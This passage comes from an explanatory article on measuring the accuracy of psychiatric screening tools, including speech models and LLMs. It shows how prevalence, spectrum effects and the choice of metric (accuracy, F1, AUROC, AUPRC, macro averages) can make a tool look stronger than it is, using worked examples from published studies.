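They left out psychiatric clinics, where the questionnaire does much worse. Inoue, Tanaka and colleagues (2012), in *Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care*, gave it to 153 new outpatients at a Japanese university hospital. A psychiatrist who had not seen the scores then interviewed each patient for about an hour. The PHQ-9 flagged 47 of the 50 patients who were in a major depressive episode, a sensitivity of 94%. It also flagged 52 of the other 103, a specificity of 50%.

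Under a stricter scoring rule, the false positives included patients with schizophrenia, panic disorder, eating disorders and insomnia. These patients had low mood, but it had not lasted continuously for two weeks.

A third of these patients were depressed. At that prevalence, the pooled sensitivity and specificity of 85% would give a PPV of 73%, but the actual PPV was 47%. The data came from one small clinic with one interviewer, but the confidence interval for specificity (40% to 60%) is well below 85%.

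### AI tools outside the setting that produced them

AI tools can lose even more accuracy in a new population. A speech model had reached an AUROC of 0.93 at telling 44 depressed patients from 52 healthy people at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, trained models on the Aachen data and tested them on 39 people in Oldenburg, another German city. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The tool flagged 95% of the depressed patients but cleared only 32% of the healthy people.

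Part of the drop had little to do with the patients' illness. In one storytelling task, depressed people had greater voice irregularities than healthy people in Aachen but smaller ones in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues attribute this to recording conditions. They also point to differences in demographics and severity between the two groups, which would be a spectrum effect. The new figures are imprecise because they come from only 39 people. Both hospitals also compared patients with healthy volunteers, so people in a real screening population could be even harder to classify.

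A larger training set does not necessarily make a tool's accuracy hold in another population. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source voice model trained on about 35,000 people. The model's AUROC was about 0.71 on two sets of general psychiatric interviews, but 0.51 on recordings of pregnant women when measured against the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts.

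The same women had also filled in a modified Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, and the model reached 0.645 against it. Wiley and colleagues suggest that the model detects distress, such as crying and sadness, while the PHQ-8 also counts tiredness and poor sleep, which pregnancy causes even without depression. This explanation is tentative because they had not planned the comparison and the modified scale used non-standard answer options. Still, both tests used the same women and the same model, so a different mix of patients cannot explain the gap.

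Reviews suggest that such results are common for speech. In *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, models that combined text and speech performed clearly worse on outside data, while models that used text alone performed about as well as the PHQ-9. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* found a median sample of only 118 people after excluding the many studies that used a self-report questionnaire instead of a clinical diagnosis.

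### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and that probability depends on how common the condition was in the data used to build the tool. If only the prevalence has changed, the correction is short:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Suppose a tool developed on equal numbers of cases and non-cases gives someone an 80% chance of having the condition. That person's odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the prevalence odds in the development sample are 50 to 50, or 1. Where the prevalence is 1%, the prevalence odds are 1 to 99, so the person's odds become 4 × 1/99, or about 0.04, a probability of about 4%.

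The formula applies Bayes' theorem twice. The tool's odds are the old prevalence odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio for the person's features, rather than for a positive result. Dividing by the old prevalence odds leaves the likelihood ratio, here 4, and multiplying that by the new prevalence odds gives the person's odds in the new population. At 1% prevalence, this tool would have to output 99% for the person to have a 50% chance of having the condition.

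The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it leaves their ranking and the AUROC unchanged. It requires that the original probabilities were right in the original setting and that the prevalence there is known. An LLM that gives "80%" without any training on labelled cases has no original prevalence to put into the formula. For a trained classifier, the prevalence to use is that of the training data after any resampling.

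Above all, the formula assumes that features are distributed as before among cases and among non-cases. A spectrum effect violates that assumption. Suppose developers compared depressed patients with healthy volunteers, and a certain pattern of poor sleep and flat speech was four times as common among the patients. In a psychiatric clinic, where the non-cases have other disorders, the pattern might be only twice as common among depressed patients as among the other patients. If a third of the clinic's patients are depressed, the formula gives someone with this pattern a 67% chance of depression, when the true figure is 50%.

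### Recalibrating with local data

When the patients differ as well as the prevalence, a clinic needs to collect new data. It runs the tool on a sample of the people it plans to screen, gives them a good reference interview, and compares the tool's probabilities with how often the condition is present. Agreement between the two is called calibration. Morgado cites a review of psychiatric models based on brain scans in which none of the studies had checked calibration.

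A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* describes an anxiety model tested on a new group of 1,468 students, 5.4% of whom were at risk of anxiety. The model had an AUROC of 0.81, but it generally overestimated risk. Its probabilities had a higher average squared error than assigning every student a risk of 5.4%.

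The simplest correction shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The prevalence correction does the same, but here the clinic estimates the shift from its own patients instead of calculating it. If the tool's high scores are also too high and its low scores too low, the clinic can shrink them towards the middle. Sometimes neither step is needed. In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, researchers tested a model for people with bipolar disorder on outside data, found no evidence that its predicted risks were systematically too high or too low, and did not shift them.

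A clinic that only needs a yes or no can choose a new cutoff. At the Japanese clinic, raising the PHQ-9 cutoff from 10 to 14 reduced false alarms from 52 to about 34, and 43 of the 50 depressed patients still screened positive. Inoue and colleagues chose and tested that cutoff on the same patients, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

If a tool becomes worse at distinguishing people with a condition from those without it in a new population, recalibration and new cutoffs cannot restore that ability. No PHQ-9 cutoff at the Japanese clinic gave a PPV above 65%, because the scores of patients with and without depression overlapped. The two groups' scores overlap even more for the speech model in Oldenburg, which has an AUROC of 0.63. Raising its cutoff would reduce false alarms, but the model would soon miss many of the depressed patients.

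Local data are also hardest to get for rare conditions, where they are needed most. Interviewing a selected subset of people and weighting the results, as in the US prevalence survey, reduces the number of interviews but not the number of people to screen. Even a sample of 10,000 US adults would include only about ten with anorexia nervosa. Ten cases might be enough to roughly adjust the tool's predicted probabilities, but they are too few to choose a new cutoff with any confidence.

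## Which scores make a weak screening tool look strong?

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of people with and without the condition:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 1% prevalence, specificity gets 99% of the weight in accuracy. The tool from the earlier worked example, with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has an accuracy of 89.95%, and would still score 89.1% if it detected no cases. At 50% prevalence, detecting no cases would cut its accuracy from 87.5% to 45%.

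A developer can raise accuracy for a rare condition by making the tool flag fewer people. At 1% prevalence, a gain of one percentage point in specificity offsets a loss of 99 points in sensitivity.

An accuracy figure therefore means little without the comparison Meehl and Rosen asked for. They wanted it compared with the accuracy reached by giving everyone the most frequent answer, now called the majority-class baseline. Readers can calculate this baseline from the number of cases, even if a paper does not report it.

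### Five language models and the baseline

Zhu and colleagues tested five LLMs on 555 interviews, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%. The table compares the best model for each condition with the baseline calculated from the case counts.

| Condition | Cases | Best accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Correct answers compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81 | 86% | 85.4% | about 3 more |
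| PTSD | 125 | 81% | 77.5% | about 20 more |
| Anxiety disorder | 150 | 72% | 73.0% | about 5 fewer |
| Any disorder | 286 | 65% | 51.5% | about 75 more |

The models improved on the baseline far more for "any disorder" than for any other label, even though their scores for it were the lowest. Their scores were highest for depression, partly because it was the least common label, but the best depression result was barely better than answering "no" in all 555 cases.

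The other models did worse. All five models were below the baseline for anxiety, and GPT-4o Mini was right only 49% of the time. At least ten of the 20 combinations of model and condition were below the baseline.

GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression, PTSD and anxiety, but the lowest, 57%, for detecting whether a person had any disorder at all. This may be because it answers "no" more readily than the other models, which would raise its accuracy when 15% to 27% of people have the condition and lower it when half do.

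Prevalence may also explain why all five models had higher accuracy for depression among men than among women. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy, for example, was 91% among men and 82% among women. Depression is generally more common among women, and probably was in this sample, which would make the baseline accuracy higher for men. The models may therefore have been no better at recognising depression in men.

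### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Researchers often replace accuracy with one of three scores. The formulas below use the four cells of the error table: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

- Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2
- F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity), which equals 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)
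- Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Balanced accuracy is what the accuracy would be if half the people had the condition. A tool that gives everyone the same answer always scores 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is low, and it ignores true negatives. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the tool's yes-or-no answers and the diagnoses. It is 1 for a perfect tool, 0 for one whose answers have no relation to the diagnoses, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

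The next table shows these scores for the tool with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The last row gives the AUPRC (explained below) of a random score.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 89.95% |
| Majority-class baseline | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| F1 from flagging everyone | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
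| Matthews correlation | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| AUPRC of a random score | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The tool detects the condition equally well in all three columns, but its F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.14. If a paper reports an F1 of 0.87 for depression and 0.14 for a rare disorder, prevalence alone could explain the gap.

The Matthews correlation also falls, though less steeply. For any tool that does better than chance, it equals the square root of the product (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1). The first bracket stays at 0.75 here, while the second drops from 0.75 to 0.08 because the PPV falls.

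Balanced accuracy, by contrast, stays at 87.5% even at 1% prevalence, where 92% of the people flagged do not have the condition. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness for this reason.

Zhu and colleagues report Matthews correlations between 0.16 and 0.38 across their models and conditions, which are much less impressive than the 86% accuracy of GPT-4.1 Mini, their most accurate model for depression. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4.1 Mini found at most about 35 of the 81 depressed people (43%), allowing for rounding. It got about three more answers right than it would have by flagging nobody, so its true positives outnumbered its false positives by about three. Finding 24 cases with 21 false alarms would give a correlation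 of 0.33, but finding 50 cases with 47 false alarms would give 0.48, which is above the highest value in the study.

### A high F1 from flagging almost everyone

F1 can be just as misleading when most of the sample has the condition. In *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) tested software that analyses a one-minute video for tiny movements of the head and neck. Their sample was 98 outpatients at a hospital in Shenzhen, China, three quarters of them aged 12 to 18. Psychiatrists interviewed each patient and rated 73 (74.5%) as having at least moderate depression.

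The software had 95.9% sensitivity, 4.0% specificity and an F1 of 0.838. It flagged 94 of the 98 patients. The table compares the software with the Self-Rating Depression Scale, a 20-item questionnaire, and with a rule that flags anyone who is positive on either test. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Cases found (of 73) | Non-cases cleared (of 25) | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
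|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video software | 70 | 1 | 0.838 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Questionnaire | 61 | 11 | 0.813 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Either one positive | 72 | 0 | 0.847 | 49% | −0.06 |
| Flagging everyone | 73 | 0 | 0.854 | 50% | 0 |

Of the people the software flagged, 74.5% had depression, the same share as in the whole sample. At this cutoff, a positive result therefore gave a clinician no information about whether a person had depression. The questionnaire was better at distinguishing people with depression from those without it, but had a lower F1 score.

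Zhu, You and colleagues conclude that the combined rule offers the best overall balance because it has the highest F1. The rule flagged 97 of the 98 patients, and the one it cleared had depression, so flagging everyone without a test would have scored higher. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 2 × prevalence ÷ (1 + prevalence), which is high when most of the sample has the condition.

The paper also says the software found 11 "silent patients" whom the questionnaire had missed, and suggests that the software picks up physical signs of depression in people who have trouble describing their feelings. The questionnaire missed 12 cases in all. Software that flagged 96% of people at random would typically find 11 or 12 of them.

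The anxiety results have the same problem. The software flagged 49 people, of whom 23 (47%) had an anxiety problem according to the psychiatrists, compared with 53% of the whole sample. The software's F1 was 0.455, the anxiety questionnaire's was 0.471 and the combination's was 0.590, all below the 0.693 that flagging everyone would have scored.

F1 depends on which group researchers call positive. If Zhu, You and colleagues had asked the software to find the people without depression, the same 98 answers would have given an F1 of 0.07. Swapping the groups does not change balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation. The researchers describe F1 as suitable for imbalanced data, and it can be when cases are the minority, because flagging everyone then gives a low F1.

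A higher cutoff might improve the depression results, since the researchers report that the software's AUROC was higher than the questionnaire's. But they propose the software as a first-line screen in schools and primary care because of its high sensitivity, which they achieved by flagging nearly everyone.

### How AUROC and AUPRC work

Accuracy, F1 and the other scores above each describe a tool at a single cutoff. AUROC and AUPRC cover every possible cutoff, so they work only for tools that give each person a numerical score, not just a yes or no.

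A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the cutoff moves. The area under it is the AUROC, which researchers can calculate by comparing every case with every non-case:

AUROC = (pairs in which the case scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ (cases × non-cases)

A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity, and the AUPRC is the area under it. Researchers usually estimate this area by going down the list of people screened from the highest score, noting the PPV each time a case appears, and averaging those values.

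Suppose a tool ranks ten people by their risk of depression, and the three who have it come first, third and sixth. Pairing each of these three cases with each of the seven people without depression gives 21 pairs. The case ranks higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17 ÷ 21, or 0.81. The PPV is 1 of 1 at the first case, 2 of 3 at the second and 3 of 6 at the third. The AUPRC is the average of these three values, 0.72.

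The next table shows what happens when researchers add 63 non-cases in two ways. In the second row, each original non-case gets nine copies with the same score. In the third row, the 63 new people are so clearly healthy that they all score below everyone else.

| Test set | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cases, 7 non-cases | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 3 cases, 70 non-cases of the same kind | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
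| 3 cases, 7 original non-cases, 63 clearly healthy people | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Adding more non-cases of the same kind lowers only the prevalence, so the AUROC stays the same while the AUPRC falls. Adding clearly healthy people raises the AUROC to 0.98, even though the tool is no better at separating the original ten. So a high AUROC for a rare condition can come from easy non-cases (a spectrum effect), but not from the rarity itself.

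### The dispute over rare conditions

Many machine-learning papers say that AUPRC is better than AUROC when cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known argument for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 cases and 1,000 non-cases, then increased the non-cases to 10,000. At a cutoff that found half of the cases, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and the PPV fell from about 75% to 25%, but the ROC curve did not change. They worried that people would see a low false alarm rate on such a curve and not realise how many false alarms it meant.

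They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. One was much better at putting cases at the very top of the list, and it had a higher AUPRC. Ranking at the top matters to a clinic that can interview only its 20 highest-scoring patients.

AUROC and AUPRC can rank different tools first. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for certain genes in a worm's DNA, where 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. The program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another had a lower AUROC (0.772) but a higher AUPRC (0.106).

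Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, ran similar simulations and reached the opposite conclusion. They sampled scores for cases and non-cases from fixed distributions, changed the share of cases from 50% to 10% to 1%, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The AUROC stayed constant, while the AUPRC changed dramatically. In their view, the AUROC should stay constant because the classifier has not changed. The PPV is indeed low when cases are rare, but anyone can calculate it from the sensitivity, the false alarm rate and the prevalence.

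Richardson and colleagues accept that the full AUROC can miss differences in performance among the highest scorers. They recommend measuring only the part of the ROC curve where the false alarm rate is low, for example below 10%. This partial measure also distinguished good from bad performance among the highest scorers in their simulations, and it did not change with prevalence. But a rare disorder would need a limit much lower than 10%.

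#### Which ranking mistakes count most

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting a ranking error affects the two measures differently. When a model ranks a non-case directly above a case, swapping them raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more if the pair is near the top.

In the ten-person ranking, two people without the condition are each placed directly above someone who has it. Swapping the people in second and third place raises the AUPRC from 0.72 to 0.83, while swapping those in fifth and sixth place raises it only to 0.76. Either swap raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86.

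McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how the model will be used, not on how rare the condition is. They recommend AUROC for general model comparison and for early screening where missing a case would do serious harm, because the cases at risk of being missed have low scores. AUPRC suits tasks where false positives are expensive, such as choosing a few molecules for costly drug experiments.

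They also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the condition is more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were cases. At each step, a program generated 15 random rearrangements of the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the higher-prevalence group and made it worse in the other. On four real datasets, the expected bias was stronger where prevalence differed more between groups, and results were mixed where prevalence was similar.

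For example, if a developer trains a depression model on both clinic patients and the general public, choosing the version with the highest AUPRC might mostly improve the ranking of clinic patients, because depression is more common among them.

The claim that AUPRC is simply better for rare conditions is repeated far more often than the evidence justifies. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 papers, of which 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Richardson and colleagues trace it to a brief remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on a new classification method, still calls AUPRC more informative than AUROC for highly imbalanced data, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

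The simulations on both sides agree. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a good AUROC does not mean most flagged people have the condition, and that it can hide poor performance among the highest scorers. These are reasons to report more than the AUROC, but they do not make AUPRC better for comparing how well a tool recognises rare and common disorders, because AUPRC changes with prevalence even when the tool's ability does not.

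#### Reading an AUPRC against its baseline

An AUPRC can also look too good when a condition is common. In *Feasibility of the development and psychometric properties of a standardized screening instrument*, Brandstetter, Ungethüm and colleagues (2025) tested a short mental health questionnaire on patients with unexplained symptoms at German centres for rare diseases. The AUROC for any mental disorder was 0.68 and the AUPRC was 0.81. They converted both into Cohen's d, a measure of how far apart two groups are, and called the AUROC a medium effect and the AUPRC a large one.

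The questionnaire did not do better on the second measure, AUPRC. Experts had diagnosed or suspected a mental disorder in 459 of the 664 patients they assessed, so a random score would have had an AUPRC of about 0.69. The paper gives the share as 35.3%, but that divides the 459 by all 1,300 participants, including a control group that the experts did not assess. Converting AUPRC to Cohen's d was also wrong, because the formula applies to AUROC.

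Reporting the prevalence next to each AUPRC prevents the first mistake. *CODE-II* (2025), a study of heart recordings, does this for every diagnosis. It also suggests dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.60 at 5% prevalence would be 12 times what random guessing would score.

However, the ratio is not a fair way to compare conditions, because a perfect tool scores 2 at 50% prevalence and 100 at 1%. In the ten-person example, adding more non-cases of the same kind raised the ratio from 2.4 to 10, though the tool had not improved. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence.

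### Matching the score to the question

Each score answers a different question. The last column shows what a tool with no ability to recognise the condition can achieve.

| Question | Score | Result without any ability |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all answers in this sample are correct? | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline |
| How well does the tool do on cases and non-cases, counting the two groups equally? | Balanced accuracy | 50% |
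| Does the tool find the cases without too many false alarms, ignoring everyone it correctly clears? | F1 | Up to 2 × prevalence ÷ (1 + prevalence) |
| How closely do the yes-or-no answers match the diagnoses in this sample? | Matthews correlation | 0 |
| How often does a case score above a non-case? | AUROC | 0.5 |
| How free of false alarms is the list in this sample, especially near the top? | AUPRC | Prevalence |
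| What share of the people flagged have the condition? | PPV | Prevalence |

AUROC is the best single score in the table for comparing how well a tool recognises depression and schizophrenia, provided that the non-cases are similarly hard to classify for both conditions. A clinic deciding whether it could cope with the people flagged would find PPV more useful, calculated at the planned cutoff and the clinic's own prevalence.

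In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures and found no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when cases are rare. They criticise AUPRC for mixing a tool's ability to separate cases from non-cases with judgements about which errors matter. They also reject the partial AUROC that Richardson and colleagues recommend, because the highest acceptable false alarm rate depends on prevalence and sensitivity.

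Their review assesses each measure against two standards. First, the measure should give the best expected score to a tool that outputs the correct probabilities. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the harm from each kind of error. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures that met neither standard. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports the same result.

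Accuracy fails the first standard at most cutoffs that clinicians would use. Suppose a clinic wants to interview everyone with at least a 10% chance of depression. A tool with correct probabilities will flag many people whose chance is 10% to 50%. A tool that wrongly put those people below 10% would have a higher accuracy, because most of them are not depressed, but it would miss people the clinic wanted to interview.

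Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Some psychiatric studies already report several types of score. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, reports the AUROC and AUPRC, as well as the PPV, sensitivity and specificity at three cutoffs.

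## What does one score pooled over many diagnoses conceal?

When a tool has to pick one diagnosis from a list, researchers usually report a single score for the whole list, most often accuracy. That accuracy is the average of the tool's sensitivities for the different conditions, weighted by how common each one is in the test set:

accuracy = sum over all conditions of (share of cases × sensitivity)

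If 80% of patients have depression and 1% have an eating disorder, a one-point gain in sensitivity for depression raises pooled accuracy as much as an 80-point gain for eating disorders.

### Micro, macro and weighted averages

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a worked example with 100 cases in three unnamed classes. The table uses the same numbers, with psychiatric names added for the classes.

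| True diagnosis | Tool says depression | Tool says schizophrenia | Tool says bipolar disorder | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (50) | 45 | 3 | 2 | 90% | 83% | 0.865 |
| Schizophrenia (30) | 5 | 25 | 0 | 83% | 74% | 0.781 |
| Bipolar disorder (20) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 50% | 83% | 0.625 |

There are three common ways to turn the last column into one number:

- A micro average adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all conditions and calculates the score once, from the totals. Here that gives 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.80.
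- A macro average counts each condition equally: (0.865 + 0.781 + 0.625) ÷ 3 = 0.76.
- A weighted average counts each condition in proportion to its number of cases: 0.5 × 0.865 + 0.3 × 0.781 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.79.

When each patient has one diagnosis and receives one answer, each wrong answer adds one false positive and one false negative to the totals. Micro-averaged sensitivity, PPV and F1 therefore all equal accuracy.

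The tool misses half of the patients with bipolar disorder, and none of the three averages makes that obvious. The macro average is the lowest, at 0.76, but a tool that is mediocre on every diagnosis could get the same score.

Macro F1 also depends on prevalence, although it counts each condition equally. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that changing the number of cases in a class can change macro F1 but not macro sensitivity. If the example had 500 depressed patients instead of 50, macro F1 could change even if the tool made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates.

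| | 50 depressed patients | 500 depressed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Macro sensitivity | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 rise because the tool identifies depression well and depression is now more common. Macro F1 falls because the tool wrongly flags some of the additional depressed patients as having the other two conditions, which lowers the PPV for both.

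Micro and macro averages can differ widely when the list of diagnoses is long. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues compared models that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. On one set of records, one model, PLM-ICD, had a micro F1 of 58.5% and a macro F1 of 21.1%. All the models performed poorly on rare codes.

### A test on 9,923 psychiatric records

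The largest psychiatric example is *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed the names of the admission diagnoses from the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres, then asked three LLMs for each patient's most likely diagnosis. The reference standard for each patient was a single diagnosis, the main one at discharge.

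The researchers ran three models in January 2025: GPT-4.0 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now, though they are still useful as evidence about measurement.

Pairs of psychiatrists marked each answer as correct, partially correct or wrong, without knowing which model had written it. A correct answer matched the ICD-10 diagnosis exactly, while a partially correct one was close, such as "mood disorder" for a patient with a manic episode. GPT-4.0 had the highest exact-match accuracy at 71.7%, followed by GLM-4-Plus at 69.3% and GPT-3.5 at 68.8%.

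Mood, psychotic and neurotic disorders made up 82% of the cases ("neurotic" is the ICD-10 term for anxiety and stress-related disorders). Eating, personality and developmental disorders together accounted for 1.7%, or 164 patients. GPT-4.0 gave an exact diagnosis for 115 of them. If it had got all 164 wrong, its overall accuracy would have dropped from 71.7% to 70.6%, and a gain of just over three percentage points on mood disorders would have offset the drop.

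Overall accuracy hides improvements in the same way. GPT-4.0 beat GPT-3.5 by only about three points overall, but it correctly diagnosed 59 of the 86 patients with personality disorders, compared with 20 for GPT-3.5. For intellectual disability, it correctly diagnosed 123 of 177, compared with 83. Together, these two improvements added 0.8 points to overall accuracy.

#### Results by category

The next table shows GPT-4.0's results under lenient scoring, in which Huang and colleagues counted partially correct answers as correct.

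| Category | Cases | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 3,646 | 90.6% | 85.7% | 0.881 |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 | 95.9% | 90.2% | 0.929 |
| Neurotic disorders | 1,991 | 83.5% | 91.3% | 0.872 |
| Childhood-onset behavioural disorders, such as ADHD | 635 | 59.2% | 96.2% | 0.733 |
| Organic disorders, such as dementia | 597 | 91.5% | 91.6% | 0.915 |
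| Substance use disorders | 243 | 94.7% | 90.6% | 0.926 |
| Intellectual disability | 177 | 81.9% | 97.3% | 0.890 |
| Personality disorders | 86 | 72.1% | 55.4% | 0.626 |
| Eating disorders and related conditions | 70 | 71.4% | 54.9% | 0.621 |
| Developmental disorders, such as autism | 8 | 100% | 30.8% | 0.471 |

PPV was above 85% in the seven largest categories but much lower in the three smallest. Sensitivity did not vary consistently with category size. It was lowest for behavioural disorders, the fourth most common category, and highest for developmental disorders, the rarest, although that category had only eight cases, too few for a reliable estimate.

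A few false positives can make the PPV for a rare diagnosis look poor. GPT-4.0 found all eight cases of developmental disorder, but its PPV was 0.308, so it must have given the diagnosis to about 26 patients (8 ÷ 0.308), about 18 of them wrongly. Since 9,915 patients did not have a developmental disorder, its specificity was about 99.8%.

GPT-4.0 found 3,299 cases of mood disorders with a PPV of 85.7%, which implies about 550 false alarms among the 6,277 other patients and a specificity of only about 91%. The model was much more likely to raise a false alarm for mood disorders than for developmental disorders, but its PPV was nearly three times as high for mood disorders because they were so much more common. With the same 91% specificity for developmental disorders, it would have raised about 870 false alarms while finding eight cases.

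Huang and colleagues found that most false alarms for developmental disorders came from patients with behavioural disorders. If 10 to 18 of the false alarms came from these 635 patients, specificity in this group was 97.2% to 98.4%, compared with 99.8% overall. Because of this spectrum effect, a children's clinic with many ADHD patients would see more false alarms for autism.

#### Partial credit and age

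Lenient scoring makes the small categories look worse by comparison. Counting partially correct answers raised GPT-4.0's sensitivity by 15 points for mood disorders, but by only about 3 points for eating and personality disorders. The gap between mood disorders and these two categories grew from about 7 points to 18 or 19. One likely reason is that mood disorders have many closely related subtypes, so a wrong answer is more often close enough to count as partially correct.

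The categories also pool different conditions. Depression and bipolar disorder are both mood disorders, so a high score for mood disorders could hide poor recognition of bipolar disorder. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalSeek-Dx*, criticise existing psychiatric benchmarks for lacking such fine diagnostic detail.

A pooled score can also make comparisons between groups of patients misleading. GPT-4.0's exact-match accuracy was 61% for adolescents and 70% for adults aged 18 to 35. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because younger patients have more varied and changeable symptoms. But the model was right about only 45% of the 635 patients with behavioural disorders, which begin in childhood. If all 635 were adolescents, its accuracy for the other adolescents would be 69%, almost the same as for young adults. Some of the 635 were probably older, so this is an upper limit on how much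 of the gap the mix of diagnoses could explain.

### A macro average with empty categories

The ten F1 scores in the table add up to 7.864, which gives a macro average of 0.786. The paper reports 0.655. The published averages for the other two models are also too low:

| Model | Sum of the ten F1 scores | Sum ÷ 10 | Published macro F1 | Divisor that gives the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
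| GPT-4.0 | 7.864 | 0.786 | 0.655 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.973 | 0.697 | 0.410 | 17 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 7.829 | 0.783 | 0.712 | 11 |

The same three divisors also reproduce the published macro averages of sensitivity and PPV to three decimal places, and nine matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The most likely explanation is that the calculation included categories with no patients. The paper mentions 11 categories, the ten psychiatric ones and "other related codes", but its tables list only ten. If a model answered with a code from outside the psychiatric chapter of ICD-10, such as one for epilepsy, the software may have created a new category. No patient had such a reference diagnosis, so the category's F1 would be zero. If this is right, GPT-4.0's answers created two empty categories, GPT-3.5's seven and GLM-4-Plus's one.

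Common software can produce this result. The documentation for scikit-learn's *classification_report*, a widely used Python function, includes an example with three cases, all from one class. Two of the three predictions are correct, which gives that class an F1 of 0.80. The report also lists two classes with no cases and scores each as zero, so the macro F1 is 0.27. The weighted F1 stays at 0.80 because empty classes have a weight of zero. GPT-4.0's results fit this pattern, since its published weighted F1 of 0.881 matches the one calculated from the ten categories.

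This is still an inference, because Huang and colleagues name only SPSS, a statistics package, and do not describe any empty categories. But a different formula cannot explain the gap. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) notes that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two calculations, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. One averages the F1 scores, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average PPV and average sensitivity. The second would give GPT-4.0 a score of 0.811, even further from 0.655.

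#### Effect on the ranking

In the published macro averages, GLM-4-Plus is well ahead of GPT-4.0, at 0.712 to 0.655. Dividing each model's summed scores by ten instead puts GPT-4.0 slightly ahead, at 0.786 to 0.783.

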